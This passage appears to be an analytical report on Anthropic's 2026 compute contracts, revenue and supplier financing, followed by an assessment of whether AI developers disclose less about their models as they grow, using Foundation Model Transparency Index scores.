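In September, Tan forecast that AI revenue would double in each of the next two years and announced a much larger deployment for Anthropic. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reported that the shares slipped about 1% after hours. Investors had probably expected most of this, and some analysts thought the forecast was conservative.

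### Why the run rate mattered

Anthropic's suppliers needed evidence that it could pay for equipment costing several times its annual sales. At $35 billion per gigawatt, the equipment for 3.5 gigawatts costs about $122.5 billion. If the equipment lasts five years, it costs $24.5 billion a year before interest, buildings and electricity. The table compares that annual cost with Anthropic's run rate on three dates.

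| Date | Run rate | Yearly equipment cost as a share of run rate |
|---|---|---|
| End of December 2025 | $9 billion | 272% |
| 6 April 2026 | $30 billion | 82% |
| 31 October 2026 | $81 billion | 30% |

Anthropic could not have paid for the equipment from its sales in December, and by April it could have done so only by spending nearly all its revenue. The agreement therefore still depended on further growth, which explains why Broadcom attached a condition about commercial success. Anthropic's total compute bill for the first half of 2026 was only $8.9 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026).

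Tan gave analysts an argument for supplying and helping to finance Anthropic and OpenAI. Each gigawatt they install could bring them $30 billion of revenue a year, he said, which would take about 18 months to cover the $45.6 billion cost of building it if they had no other expenses. But they have other large expenses, including electricity, staff and training compute. Downing reported an estimate that less than a third of Anthropic's first-half compute bill was for serving customers.

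Tan's figure also implies a demanding revenue target for Anthropic. By September, Broadcom expected to supply it with a total of 16 gigawatts by the end of 2028. At $30 billion a year per gigawatt, that capacity would bring in $480 billion a year, about six times Anthropic's October run rate. Anthropic would reach that in about 14 months at October's growth rate, but would need more than three years at the August and September rate.

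### Suppliers that finance their customer

Anthropic's S-1 showed that Broadcom was also willing to lend it up to $42 billion directly (Reuters, via KSL, *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*). *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the interest compounds instead of being due in cash. At 9%, if Anthropic borrows $1 billion for rent and repays it after five years, it will owe about $1.54 billion.

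Eight weeks earlier, Thuener had told analysts that Broadcom brought in outside investors to fund such deals "rather than providing the direct financing ourselves". The loan limit equals Mizuho's estimate of Broadcom's 2027 sales to Anthropic. If that limit is separate from the $29 billion exposure on the 2026 equipment, Broadcom could have as much as $71 billion at risk, about the same as its expected sales from the original 3.5 gigawatts.

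Lending to a customer can still be good business, because Broadcom earns interest as well as a profit on the chips. Thuener called Broadcom's guarantees low-risk because the equipment would keep some value. But TPUs would probably be worth least when demand for AI was weak, which is also when Anthropic would be most likely to miss payments. Sales that Broadcom finances itself are therefore worth less to it than cash sales.

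Google, which increased its investment in Anthropic in spring 2026, has a similar mix of interests. Rijo reported that Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets, so Anthropic's sales affect how much Anthropic can raise as well as how much it can spend. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026) described Google's further right to buy up to $10 billion of Anthropic's shares at the offer price. Using that right would reduce what Anthropic could draw from a separate financing facility, so not all of the $10 billion would be extra money.

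Anthropic has in turn committed to pay Google at least $121.3 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. The payments are due only as Google delivers the capacity. The total equals about four years of sales at the April run rate, or 18 months at October's. This commitment is much firmer than the one Broadcom described in April, but it covers Anthropic's purchases from Google in general, so it can't be used as the price of the April agreement.

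### Changes and deliveries since April

In June, Tan said the April agreement covered 5 gigawatts, not 3.5. The companies may have enlarged it, or Tan may have included capacity that the first figure left out, since Broadcom had called the 3.5 gigawatts "part of" what Anthropic had committed to. In September, Tan said Anthropic would install those 5 gigawatts in 2027 and another 10 in 2028.

Much of the April agreement was probably not yet a firm order when Tan spoke in June. Broadcom booked just over $30 billion of AI chip orders from all its customers in the quarter that ended on 3 May, but 3.5 gigawatts would have cost $39 billion even at the lowest estimate of $11 billion per gigawatt.

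As of early December 2026, Anthropic had received none of the capacity in the April agreement, because deliveries start in 2027. Broadcom was still supplying the earlier gigawatt. In the quarter to 2 August, it shipped large numbers of Ironwood TPUs, the generation Anthropic is using in 2026, and it planned to speed up those shipments the next quarter. Production of the next generation, the TPU 8i, had begun, but the first chips went to Google.

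Tan named land, power and finished buildings as a major constraint on the schedule, along with supplies of memory and substrates, the bases on which chips are mounted. Broadcom plans to start making substrates in Singapore in fiscal 2027, but it can do little about power shortages at data centers.

Broadcom (2026) forecast $21.7 billion of AI chip revenue for the quarter that ended on 1 November, up from $16.7 billion the previous quarter, and is due to report the result on 9 December. A large shortfall could mean that sites or parts are already delaying the first gigawatt, and Anthropic is supposed to install five times as much in 2027.

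## How much of the revenue reached chip and cloud suppliers

Anthropic spent about $18.8 billion on compute in the first nine months of 2026, or 56 cents per dollar of revenue. Nearly all of this was rent paid to other companies. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) noted that Anthropic spent only $482 million on its own property and equipment in the first half. Including the cloud platforms' cut of sales would raise the suppliers' share of first-half revenue from 55 cents to about 71 cents per dollar.

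### Revenue per dollar of compute

Anthropic's S-1 includes a ratio called compute efficiency, which is revenue divided by the cost of compute and infrastructure. Tully reported that the ratio rose from 0.69 in the fourth quarter of 2025 to 2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. He also wrote that the company collected 67 cents per dollar of compute in the fourth quarter, which differs slightly from 0.69, but either figure implies a compute cost of about $3.0 billion for that quarter.

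| Quarter | Revenue | Compute cost | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth, 2025 | $2.04 billion | about $3.0 billion | 0.67–0.69 |
| First, 2026 | $4.73 billion | about $3.3 billion | 1.4 |
| Second, 2026 | $11.56 billion | $5.6 billion | 2.08 |
| Third, 2026 | $16.96 billion | $9.86 billion | 1.72 |

The first-quarter cost is the first half's $8.9 billion minus the second quarter's $5.6 billion. The third-quarter cost comes from Sean.

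Suppliers can earn more even when the ratio rises. Their income from Anthropic nearly doubled between the fourth quarter and the second, while the ratio tripled. They received a larger share of each additional dollar of revenue when the ratio fell. About 33 cents of each additional dollar went to compute from the first quarter to the second, and 80 cents did from the second to the third.

Serving customers accounted for only $2.4 billion, or about 27%, of the first-half compute bill, according to Kahn. Most of the rest went on developing new models. Suppliers' income from Anthropic therefore depended more on how much it spent on new models than on how much customers used the existing ones. Kahn's figure of $9.7 billion for research compute is more than the whole compute bill, so it probably includes other research costs such as salaries.

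### From compute costs to profit

At a ratio of 2.08, Anthropic has 52 cents of each dollar of revenue left after compute, and from that it must pay staff, sales partners and other costs. In the second quarter it had $6.0 billion left after compute and spent $5.0 billion of it on everything else, which produced an operating profit of $974 million, or 8% of revenue. It had an operating loss of about $1.7 billion in the first quarter, so its operating loss for the first half was $693 million.

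The net loss for the same six months was $80.7 billion. Almost all of the difference comes from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion and can exchange the loan for 100 million shares. If the shares rise from $10 to $40, the loan is worth $4 billion to the investor, and a company that values its notes at market price must record a $3 billion loss. No cash leaves the company, and the debt disappears when the investor takes the shares.

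Anthropic's notes produced a large loss because investors raised the company's valuation from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in May. Mowshowitz considered the notes already converted for practical purposes. The $80.7 billion loss is therefore not evidence that Anthropic sells Claude below cost. According to Tully, operations brought in $3.93 billion of cash in the first half, and $3.45 billion was left after capital spending.

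Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. Rijo quotes two main reasons from the amended filing. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments, which cost "significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts. It also recorded $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a program that matches donations. Without the non-cash charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

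Short-term compute made up about half of the quarter's compute bill. If it cost 13% more than multi-year capacity, the extra cost equaled the operating loss. But the premium would have to be about 50% to explain all of the fall in the ratio of revenue to compute spending, from 2.08 to 1.72. If the premium was lower, Anthropic must also have bought more compute relative to its sales.

In June, PitchBook said the third quarter would be the real test of Anthropic's margins, because the company had been getting a discount on its newest capacity, rented from SpaceX. It wrote that the case against Anthropic's profitability would collapse if compute costs stayed at the same share of revenue after the discount ended. That share rose from 48% to 58%, which supports PitchBook's suspicion that the second quarter looked unusually good, though the business would still have been profitable without the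 donation charges.

### The contracts with Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and SpaceX

The table gives the four largest cloud contracts as described in the filing and its amendments. Google's is included for comparison.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | at least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Must pay any shortfall below the minimum |
| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it |
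| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | If Microsoft commits a breach, or for capacity it hasn't delivered |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 into 2029 | 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |

The contract Amazon and Anthropic signed in April 2026 covers up to 5 gigawatts of capacity using Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip, according to InterCapital. On 20 April, Amazon also invested $5 billion in Anthropic and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more if Anthropic met certain milestones, according to AllMind. If Anthropic spends less than the agreed minimum on compute, it must pay Amazon the difference.

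In November 2025, Anthropic committed to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's Azure cloud, a minimum that has since risen to $44.9 billion. At the same time, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia up to $10 billion. Nvidia earns most of what it makes from Anthropic indirectly, by selling chips to the companies that rent them out.

The SpaceX deal changed the most. Anthropic announced on 6 May that it would rent all of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis, but gave no price. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the terms that each company later filed. SpaceX's prospectus of 12 June listed a price of $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for about 325,000 Nvidia chips, with lower fees in May and June, for a total of about $45 billion. A draft of Anthropic's S-1 put the maximum at $84.5 billion, according to a Reuters report summarized in *Anthropic与SpaceX算力协议规模曝光，最高达845亿美元较此前披露翻倍*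 (龙). The public S-1 raised it to $120.5 billion, with payments of about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expected to happen in December.

The widely quoted figure of $1.25 billion a month for Anthropic's payments to SpaceX is out of date. At $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic would pay SpaceX $37 billion a year. That is more than the roughly $34 billion a year it would owe Google, Amazon and Microsoft combined if its minimum commitments to them were spread evenly over time.

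SpaceX probably supplied nearly all of the expensive short-term compute in the third quarter. Its accounts show that an unnamed "Customer B" accounted for 34.5% of its $14.575 billion in revenue that quarter. That is $5.03 billion, almost exactly the $5.0 billion Anthropic reported for short-term compute. *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg identified Customer B as Anthropic. Neither Anthropic nor SpaceX has confirmed this.

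The suppliers' filings are of limited use for checking the other contracts. Cape Fear Advisors pointed out that Amazon's and Google's deals appear there only within larger totals. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) counted 18 supply, investment and hosting relationships and found that the two sides named each other in only four. Akamai, a cloud company, disclosed a commitment from Anthropic of about $11.6 billion, but Anthropic's prospectus doesn't name Akamai.

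### Adding up the commitments

News reports gave very different totals because they counted different contracts, and because Anthropic left the overall figure blank in October.

| Count | Total | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Kahn, four suppliers | $389.9 billion | Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX |
| Kahn, all cloud purchases | $475 billion | The same four plus others such as Nscale and Lambda |
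| Forlini | $542–567 billion | $417 billion of commitments plus an estimate for later capacity |
| Tully | $630 billion | Seven contracts for cloud services and equipment leases |
| Kahn, with leases | up to $750 billion | Cloud purchases plus chip leases |
| Mowshowitz | roughly $800 billion | All compute commitments |
| Filing of 10 November | $900.9 billion | All purchase and lease obligations |

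The $389.9 billion is the sum of the four contracts in the previous table, with Google's at the $114.5 billion given in the October filing. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) includes $125–150 billion of capacity for 2028 to 2031, which is Anthropic's estimate of further TPU purchases. Anthropic leaves that estimate out of its own table of obligations.

Tully's $630 billion covers seven large contracts. About 70% of it, or $441 billion, is non-cancellable. SpaceX's $120.5 billion probably makes up most of the remaining $189 billion.

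The estimate of roughly $800 billion is close to the sum of three figures in the October filing:

1. At the end of June, Anthropic had purchase commitments of $265.6 billion.
2. It had also signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started.
3. After June, it added about $245 billion in new or larger minimum commitments.

These add up to $832 billion, but Global Data Center Hub warned that the filing's measures overlap. The gap between $630 billion and $800 billion is probably mostly building leases and power arrangements, some of which last 20 years.

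The best total of Anthropic's commitments is now the $900.9 billion in the amendment of 10 November, because Anthropic calculated it and it covers both purchases and leases. That is about 11 times the October run rate of $81 billion. At the end of 2025, purchase commitments and leases that had not yet started came to about $105 billion, nearly 12 times the $9 billion run rate. Commitments have therefore grown at about the same pace as sales, so a misleading run rate would have been a serious problem for Anthropic's suppliers.

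### The revenue needed to pay for them

The payments run until 2045, so their schedule matters more than the total. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months to September 2027 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030.

1. Subtract the first year's $70.7 billion from $451.6 billion. That leaves $380.9 billion for the 39 months from October 2027 to December 2030.
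2. Divide by 3.25 years, which gives an average of $117 billion a year.
3. Multiply by the revenue Anthropic needs per dollar of compute. The third-quarter ratio of 1.72 was about enough to break even, and the second-quarter ratio of 2.08 produced an 8% operating margin.

| | Year to September 2027 | Yearly average, October 2027 to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Payments due | $71 billion | $117 billion |
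| Revenue needed at 1.72 | $122 billion | $202 billion |
| Revenue needed at 2.08 | $147 billion | $244 billion |

This agrees with Williams, who wrote that annual revenue would have to reach hundreds of billions of dollars. The further TPU purchases would add about $31–38 billion a year from 2028, raising the required revenue to $255–320 billion.

To earn $122 billion to $147 billion in the first year, Anthropic would have to increase its run rate from $71 billion at the end of September 2026 to between $193 billion and $264 billion a year later, which is 2.7-fold to 3.7-fold growth. October's pace would give 4.8-fold growth over a year, but the pace of August and September would give 1.7-fold. Anthropic can afford the commitments if growth stays near October's pace, but they are uncomfortably large if the pace of August and September is typical.

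Dario Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans its capacity around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects, so that it can still pay if demand disappoints. But a company that orders too little has to rent more at short notice, which can be expensive, as the third quarter showed.

### Does the money go in a circle?

Amazon and Google each invest in Anthropic, rent computers to it and resell its models for a cut of each sale. They also record gains when Anthropic's valuation rises. Critics argue that the investments pay for the compute, and that this makes demand for AI look stronger than it is and raises the value of the suppliers' stakes.

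In June, PitchBook noted that Amazon and Google were Anthropic's largest investors and its largest sources of revenue. It guessed that the two might account for 15–30% of Anthropic's revenue. If either pulled back, Anthropic could lose both sales and funding.

The reply is that outside customers pay the bills, and the filed accounts allow several tests of it.

Customers did not pay enough to cover Anthropic's costs in 2025. Compute alone cost about $7.3 billion, or 160% of revenue, so investors' money must have paid for some of it. Customers' payments appear to have covered costs in the first half of 2026, when operations generated $3.93 billion in cash after paying for compute and other running costs. A company can improve its cash flow by paying bills late, but Tully's figure for adjusted operating profit, which counts costs when they arise but excludes pay in shares, was also positive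 for the period, at $1.62 billion.

Mowshowitz reported that Anthropic had raised $141 billion from investors and still had $131 billion on hand, so it had used only about $10 billion. PitchBook wrote that the company had "deployed" $126.8 billion, which confuses raising money with spending it.

Even if Anthropic spent everything Amazon and Microsoft may invest on purchases from them, it would have to fund most of those purchases from other sources. Amazon's April investment could reach $25 billion, which is 23% of the minimum Anthropic owes Amazon. Microsoft's investment could reach $5 billion, or 11% of the minimum Anthropic owes Microsoft.

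Three of Anthropic's suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also use Claude themselves. Their own use accounted for at most a quarter of revenue, and probably far less, because the five largest customers together supplied only a quarter. The three companies also handle much larger sales of Claude to other businesses, but the money for those sales comes from the businesses that buy it.

The critics were therefore partly right about 2025 but mostly wrong about 2026. The accounts can't show how many of Anthropic's customers are AI start-ups spending investors' money, so some of the demand could still depend on investors' enthusiasm for AI.

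The argument is stronger for the suppliers' investment gains. Fortune (2026) predicted that Amazon and Google would be among the biggest winners from Anthropic's stock market listing. Amazon's stake is capped at 12%, according to Rijo. At the May valuation of $965 billion, a stake of that size would be worth about $116 billion, more than Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon over ten years. Such gains are real if Amazon can sell at that price, but they aren't income from selling compute. Their size also depends on how each company values its holdings. Cape Fear Advisors found that Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same notes differed by $15.7 billion.

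Anthropic's future purchases could also become more circular. Besides Broadcom's $42 billion, Forlini reported potential financing of $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. The total is $77 billion, or 17% of what Anthropic has to pay by the end of 2030. If Anthropic borrows it all, the suppliers' own loans will fund a sizable part of their sales to the company.

### What a revenue shortfall would do to each supplier

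Anthropic could survive several years without growth. If its revenue stayed at $81 billion a year from October 2026 to the end of 2030, and its costs other than compute stayed at the third-quarter pace of about $23 billion a year, excluding donation charges, it would have about $58 billion a year to spend on compute.

1. Revenue over the 4.25 years would be $344 billion.
2. Compute commitments would cost $452 billion and everything else about $96 billion, for a total of $548 billion.
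3. The shortfall would be $204 billion.
4. Anthropic had $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and CBS News reported that its share sale raised $81.3 billion. Together that is $213 billion.

The cash would barely cover the gap if Anthropic received all the proceeds of the share sale and bought no more compute. The company would then enter 2031 with almost no cash and about $450 billion of commitments left. If revenue fell, it would run out of cash years earlier.

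SpaceX would probably be hurt first, because Anthropic can give notice on one agreement from the end of January 2027 and on the other from the end of March. If Anthropic left both as early as possible, it would pay at most about $40 billion (13 months at $3.1 billion a month) of the $120.5 billion, and SpaceX would lose its largest customer. Anthropic will supply about half of SpaceX's revenue once it pays the full rate, if the rest of that revenue stays at its third-quarter level.

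SpaceX told the Securities and Exchange Commission in June that it could easily find other customers for the capacity because compute was scarce. That is convincing if Anthropic loses customers to OpenAI or Google, which would need more computers to serve them, but much less so if businesses cut their AI spending altogether. SpaceX can also end the agreements on 90 days' notice, which would force Anthropic to replace a large part of its compute. PitchBook estimated in June, when the deal was much smaller, that an emergency move would cost $3–5 billion.

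Amazon is far better protected, because Anthropic owes it minimum payments even if the capacity goes unused. Those payments average only $11 billion a year, but they make up about 19% of the $578 billion of future business that Amazon's cloud division had under contract at the end of September. Amazon would also lose some of its cut of Claude sales if those sales fell, and a 10% fall in Anthropic's value could cost it more than $11 billion on its stake. Google has a similar mix of contract income, sales fees and shares.

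**Microsoft** has the smallest commitment of the three and a smaller investment. Its main risk is late delivery, because Anthropic can cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered. According to Sean, Microsoft told investors in October that some of the chips it rents from others were arriving late. In a downturn, Anthropic would have a strong reason to cancel undelivered capacity.

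Nvidia would keep the money from chips it had already sold, and the companies that bought them would bear the loss. Nvidia would lose sales later if those companies ordered fewer chips, and it could also lose money on its investment of up to $10 billion.

Smaller suppliers have fewer other customers to rely on. Wallstreetcn reported in September that Microsoft and Anthropic accounted for 85% of the $103 billion of contracts held by Nscale, a data-center company. Developers of buildings and power plants wait longest to be paid. A chip lease lasts about five years, but some of Anthropic's power and data-center agreements last 20, and developers can borrow against them. If Anthropic stopped paying in the 2030s, a cloud company could rent its chips to someone else, but the owner of a gas plant built for one data center would need a new tenant at the same site.

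## Judging the warning that AI companies disclose less as they grow

Most large AI developers disclosed less about their models in 2025 than in 2024. But the fall in disclosure scores that Axios reported in April 2026 was nearly three times as large as the fall among companies scored in both years. The scores also predate most of Anthropic's growth.

### The argument in the column

On 29 April 2026, three weeks after Anthropic announced its $30 billion run rate, Axios published a column called "We've been warned". It listed six facts, all said to come from the previous 60 days:

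1. AI was the fastest-growing product category in history. The evidence was Anthropic's run rate and its number of million-dollar customers.
2. Anthropic had built a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it did not plan to release to the general public because the model was so good at breaking into operating systems and browsers.
3. AI was now building AI. Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, had said that "pretty much 100%" of the code written at Anthropic was AI-generated.
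4. Companies were becoming less transparent as their models became more powerful, and the federal government required "zero transparency". The evidence was the fall from 58 to 40 in the Foundation Model Transparency Index.
5. Resentment of AI was growing. Attackers had twice targeted the home of OpenAI's Sam Altman in one week.
6. Investors' fear of AI agents had taken $2 trillion off the value of software companies in ten weeks.

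Axios concluded that AI's growth, power and risk had outpaced the public's understanding of it. The column linked secrecy to the power of the models and did not claim that revenue caused the secrecy.

### Where the evidence came from

Axios took the fall from 58 to 40 from the AI Index, an annual report by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). The relevant chapter, Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), takes the numbers from the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The index's researchers had announced them on 9 December 2025 in Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), so the two reports contain the same finding. Two of those researchers, Rishi Bommasani and Nestor Maslej, also contributed to the AI Index chapter.

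After the numbers, Axios quoted what it called the report's "direct finding", that "the most capable models are now the least transparent". The finding comes from a different chapter of Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) and is based on Epoch AI's list of notable models. Developers released 81 of the list's 102 models for 2025 without training code and made the code fully open for only 4. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclosed the size, training data volume or training time of several of their largest models. These findings are separate evidence of secrecy, but only about how companies build models.

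The index scores were much older than 60 days. The researchers assessed each company's flagship model as of May 2025, which for Anthropic was Claude 4, and first scored the companies that July and August. The scores therefore can't show whether Anthropic became more secretive as its run rate rose to $30 billion in early 2026.

No newer edition had come out by early December 2026. Wan and colleagues published the 2025 paper in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, but it is the same study.

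### How the index is scored

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the full method. The researchers score each company on 100 questions, called indicators, and give one point for each question the company has publicly answered in enough detail. In 2025, 34 indicators covered what goes into a model (such as training data and compute), 30 covered the model and its testing, and 36 covered its use and effects after release.

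A high score means that a company has disclosed a lot, not that its model is safe. A company gets the same point for publishing alarming test results as for publishing reassuring ones. It can also get a point for saying that it lacks a piece of information and naming the supplier that has it.

Two researchers independently scored every indicator. They agreed on 89% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. Companies could then correct or add to the record, which raised scores by almost 10 points on average. A company's score therefore depends partly on how much effort it puts into answering.

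Anthropic scored 36 in 2023, 51 in 2024 and 46 in 2025, when it came fourth of 13 companies. (The paper gives 43 in one passage, but 46 fits the published average.) The table shows how much of each topic Anthropic disclosed in 2025.

| Topic | Anthropic | Average of 13 companies |
|---|---|---|
| How it acquired training data | 25% | 31% |
| Size and makeup of training data | 0% | 15% |
| Compute used for training | 0% | 26% |
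| Tests of what the model can do | 25% | 40% |
| Tests of the model's risks | 60% | 32% |
| Safeguards built into the model | 80% | 37% |
| Monitoring and incidents after release | 57% | 43% |
| How much and for what people use the model | 60% | 25% |
| Who uses the model, and its benefits | 29% | 29% |

Anthropic disclosed almost nothing about how it built Claude 4, earning only 3 of the 34 points for what goes into a model. It earned 43 of the other 66 points and was more open than most companies about risks and safeguards.

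### Why 58 and 40 are hard to compare

Three things changed between the 2024 and 2025 editions.

First, the questions changed. Of the 100 indicators in 2025, 55 were new, 36 were rewritten, split or merged, and only 9 stayed the same. The researchers also set a higher standard for some answers. In 2024, a company could earn a point for loosely describing several things its model could do. In 2025, it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have. A company that disclosed the same information in both years could therefore lose points.

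The group of companies changed too. Five of the 14 from 2024 dropped out, and four joined: Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI. The five that left had averaged about 63 points, while the newcomers averaged 21.5. Comparing only the nine companies that appear in both editions removes this effect.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 |
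| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | −9 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 |
| Average | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 |

The average for these nine companies fell by 6 points, against 17 for the index as a whole, so almost two-thirds of the index's fall came from the change of companies. (The index's exact 2025 average was 40.69, which Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) rounds to 41.) Among the nine, large gains at IBM and Writer offset much of the decline at the other seven, which lost an average of 15 points.

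The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report on their own practices also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Participation matters because a company's own report can include information it has never published. In 2025, the researchers wrote the initial reports for six companies from public documents. Those six averaged 25 points, compared with 54 for the seven that wrote their own.

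Anthropic was one of the six and had submitted its own report the year before. It did comment on its initial scores, but the change in method could still account for some of its 5-point fall. Being less willing to take part is also a kind of secrecy, but it differs from withdrawing information that used to be public.

Whether disclosure appears to have fallen also depends on the starting year. Six companies, including Anthropic, appear in all three editions of the index. Their average score rose from 36 in 2023 to 54 in 2024, then fell to 43 in 2025. That was still higher than in 2023, although the questions had become stricter.

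The best evidence of a real decline is information that companies once gave and later withheld. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped giving the size of its training data. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, its flagship model. Fewer companies described the stages of training, and Anthropic was among those that earned no point for this. These losses are few, but they don't depend on how the researchers calculated an average.

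### Disclosing accounts and disclosing models

None of the 100 indicators covers revenue or profit. The closest is the cost of building the flagship model, which only IBM and Writer disclosed in 2025. IBM reported a cost of about $10 million for its Granite 3 8B model. Anthropic could therefore publish all the financial information investors need and barely raise its score on the index.

Investors learned from Anthropic's S-1 how much the company spent on compute, but that total doesn't show how much computation went into any one model. Outsiders would need that figure to tell whether AI is improving mainly through bigger training runs or through better methods. In *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, Ritchie (2026) argued in December that the answer matters because a shortage of chips and power would slow bigger training runs but not better methods. No developer of a leading model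 had published the figure. Outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of 30, and most of the leading models of the past year had no estimate.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day after its revenue post, and initially gave access to just over 40 organizations. It wanted defenders to find and fix security flaws before attackers had a tool as good. Over the following months, the S-1 gave the public audited accounts of Anthropic's business, but the public could not try Mythos Preview, then the company's most powerful model.

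Anthropic published a long system card for Mythos Preview, a report describing what the model can do, what risks it poses and how Anthropic tested it. So restricting the release reduced access more than disclosure. Outsiders could read the test results, but most could not check them. The security argument for limiting access is strong, because a model that finds flaws for defenders would also find them for criminals. The same argument is much weaker as a reason to withhold the sources of the training data.

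Going public gives investors rights to information about a company's business, but it doesn't give researchers much information about its models. Meta, a listed company, published audited accounts throughout, yet it became more secretive about its models and its transparency score fell by almost half. Anthropic and OpenAI both scored higher than Meta, though neither published accounts in 2025.

### Does growth make companies secretive?

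Anthropic had the second-smallest decline in score of the seven companies. If fast revenue growth caused secrecy, its decline should have been among the largest. Its revenue grew more than a hundredfold between 2023 and 2025, yet its score was 10 points higher in 2025 than in 2023. The two steepest falls were at Mistral, a much smaller French company, and Meta, which let people download its Llama models for free.

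Nine companies are too few to rule out an effect of growth on disclosure, especially since the questions changed. But the scores don't support the simple claim that AI companies disclose less as they grow, and three other explanations fit the scores better.

**Competition** is the reason companies give most often. Anthropic used the same sentence about protecting its competitive advantages and intellectual property to explain why it didn't disclose information for 27 of the 100 indicators. Google argued that the amount of compute, combined with a model's size and a summary of its training data, could help rivals work out its methods. This argument is plausible, though it clearly serves the companies' interests. The fall in Mistral's score also fits it, since the researchers scored a model with freely downloadable weights in 2024 and a closed commercial one in 2025.

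Growth could indirectly contribute to companies disclosing less, because a secret is worth more when it protects $30 billion of annual sales than $100 million. Wan and colleagues also connect the withdrawn disclosures to AI's change from a research field into a commercial market. But that explanation concerns the value of the whole market, so a company with slow sales would have the same reason to keep its methods secret.

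The legal risk is easiest to see in training data. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a copyright case brought by authors. A developer that publishes a list of its sources could give future plaintiffs evidence. This would explain why even companies that give their models away disclose less about data than about any other topic. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases, and none came with the full recipe for its data. Publishing test results that show a model is dangerous might also help someone who later sues over harm it caused.

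Security is a good reason to withhold some details, but companies use it too broadly. Google warned that disclosing data sources could help attackers poison the data, and that technical details could help them reverse-engineer its models. Yet Google and Anthropic both described how they protect their models from theft, even though the security objection is presumably strongest there. This suggests companies can often publish a useful summary without helping attackers.

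IBM and Writer show that a company can disclose far more and stay in business. IBM earned all 34 points for disclosing what goes into a model, including data and compute. Both companies sell mainly to other businesses, which may want to know where a model's data came from before relying on it. The four companies in the index that focused on business customers averaged 68 points, compared with 30 for those that served both businesses and consumers.

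Anthropic is in the second group because it has a consumer app, but most of its revenue comes from businesses and developers. Business buyers evidently bought Claude without knowing how it was built. If they had insisted on knowing, Anthropic's growth should have made it more open. IBM also had less to lose by disclosing, because a $10 million model is not at the frontier and few rivals would want to copy it. IBM's score shows that disclosure is possible, but not how much Anthropic or OpenAI would lose by it.

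The researchers conclude that differences between companies mostly reflect how much each one chooses to prioritize transparency. That explanation fits the range of scores, from 14 to 95, better than any industry-wide pressure does.

### Anthropic's system cards and risk reports

The strongest objection to the Axios warning is that Anthropic still publishes a lot about its models. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a collection of several developers' reports on their models, covers at least seven Claude models, from Opus 4.7 to Mythos 5.1. Since February 2026, Anthropic has also published risk reports, which assess the danger its models pose as a group and the measures the company takes against that danger. With Mythos Preview, it released a separate report on the risk that the model might act against its developers' intentions.

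The index credited Anthropic for earlier work of this kind. In 2025 it was one of four companies that tested a model's risks before release and published the results on release, and one of three that published evidence on how well their safeguards worked. The researchers also called Anthropic a leader in disclosing how people use its models, after it published an analysis of one million conversations. The index did not count any of the 2026 reports because they came out too late.

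Anthropic chooses most of the tests in these reports and decides what to include. Only IBM published enough of its risk tests in 2025 for outsiders to repeat them. A system card can also run to hundreds of pages without giving the amount of compute or a usable list of data sources. Extra detail on one subject, whether risk in a system card or finances in an S-1, doesn't make up for missing information on another, such as data sources or safety tests.

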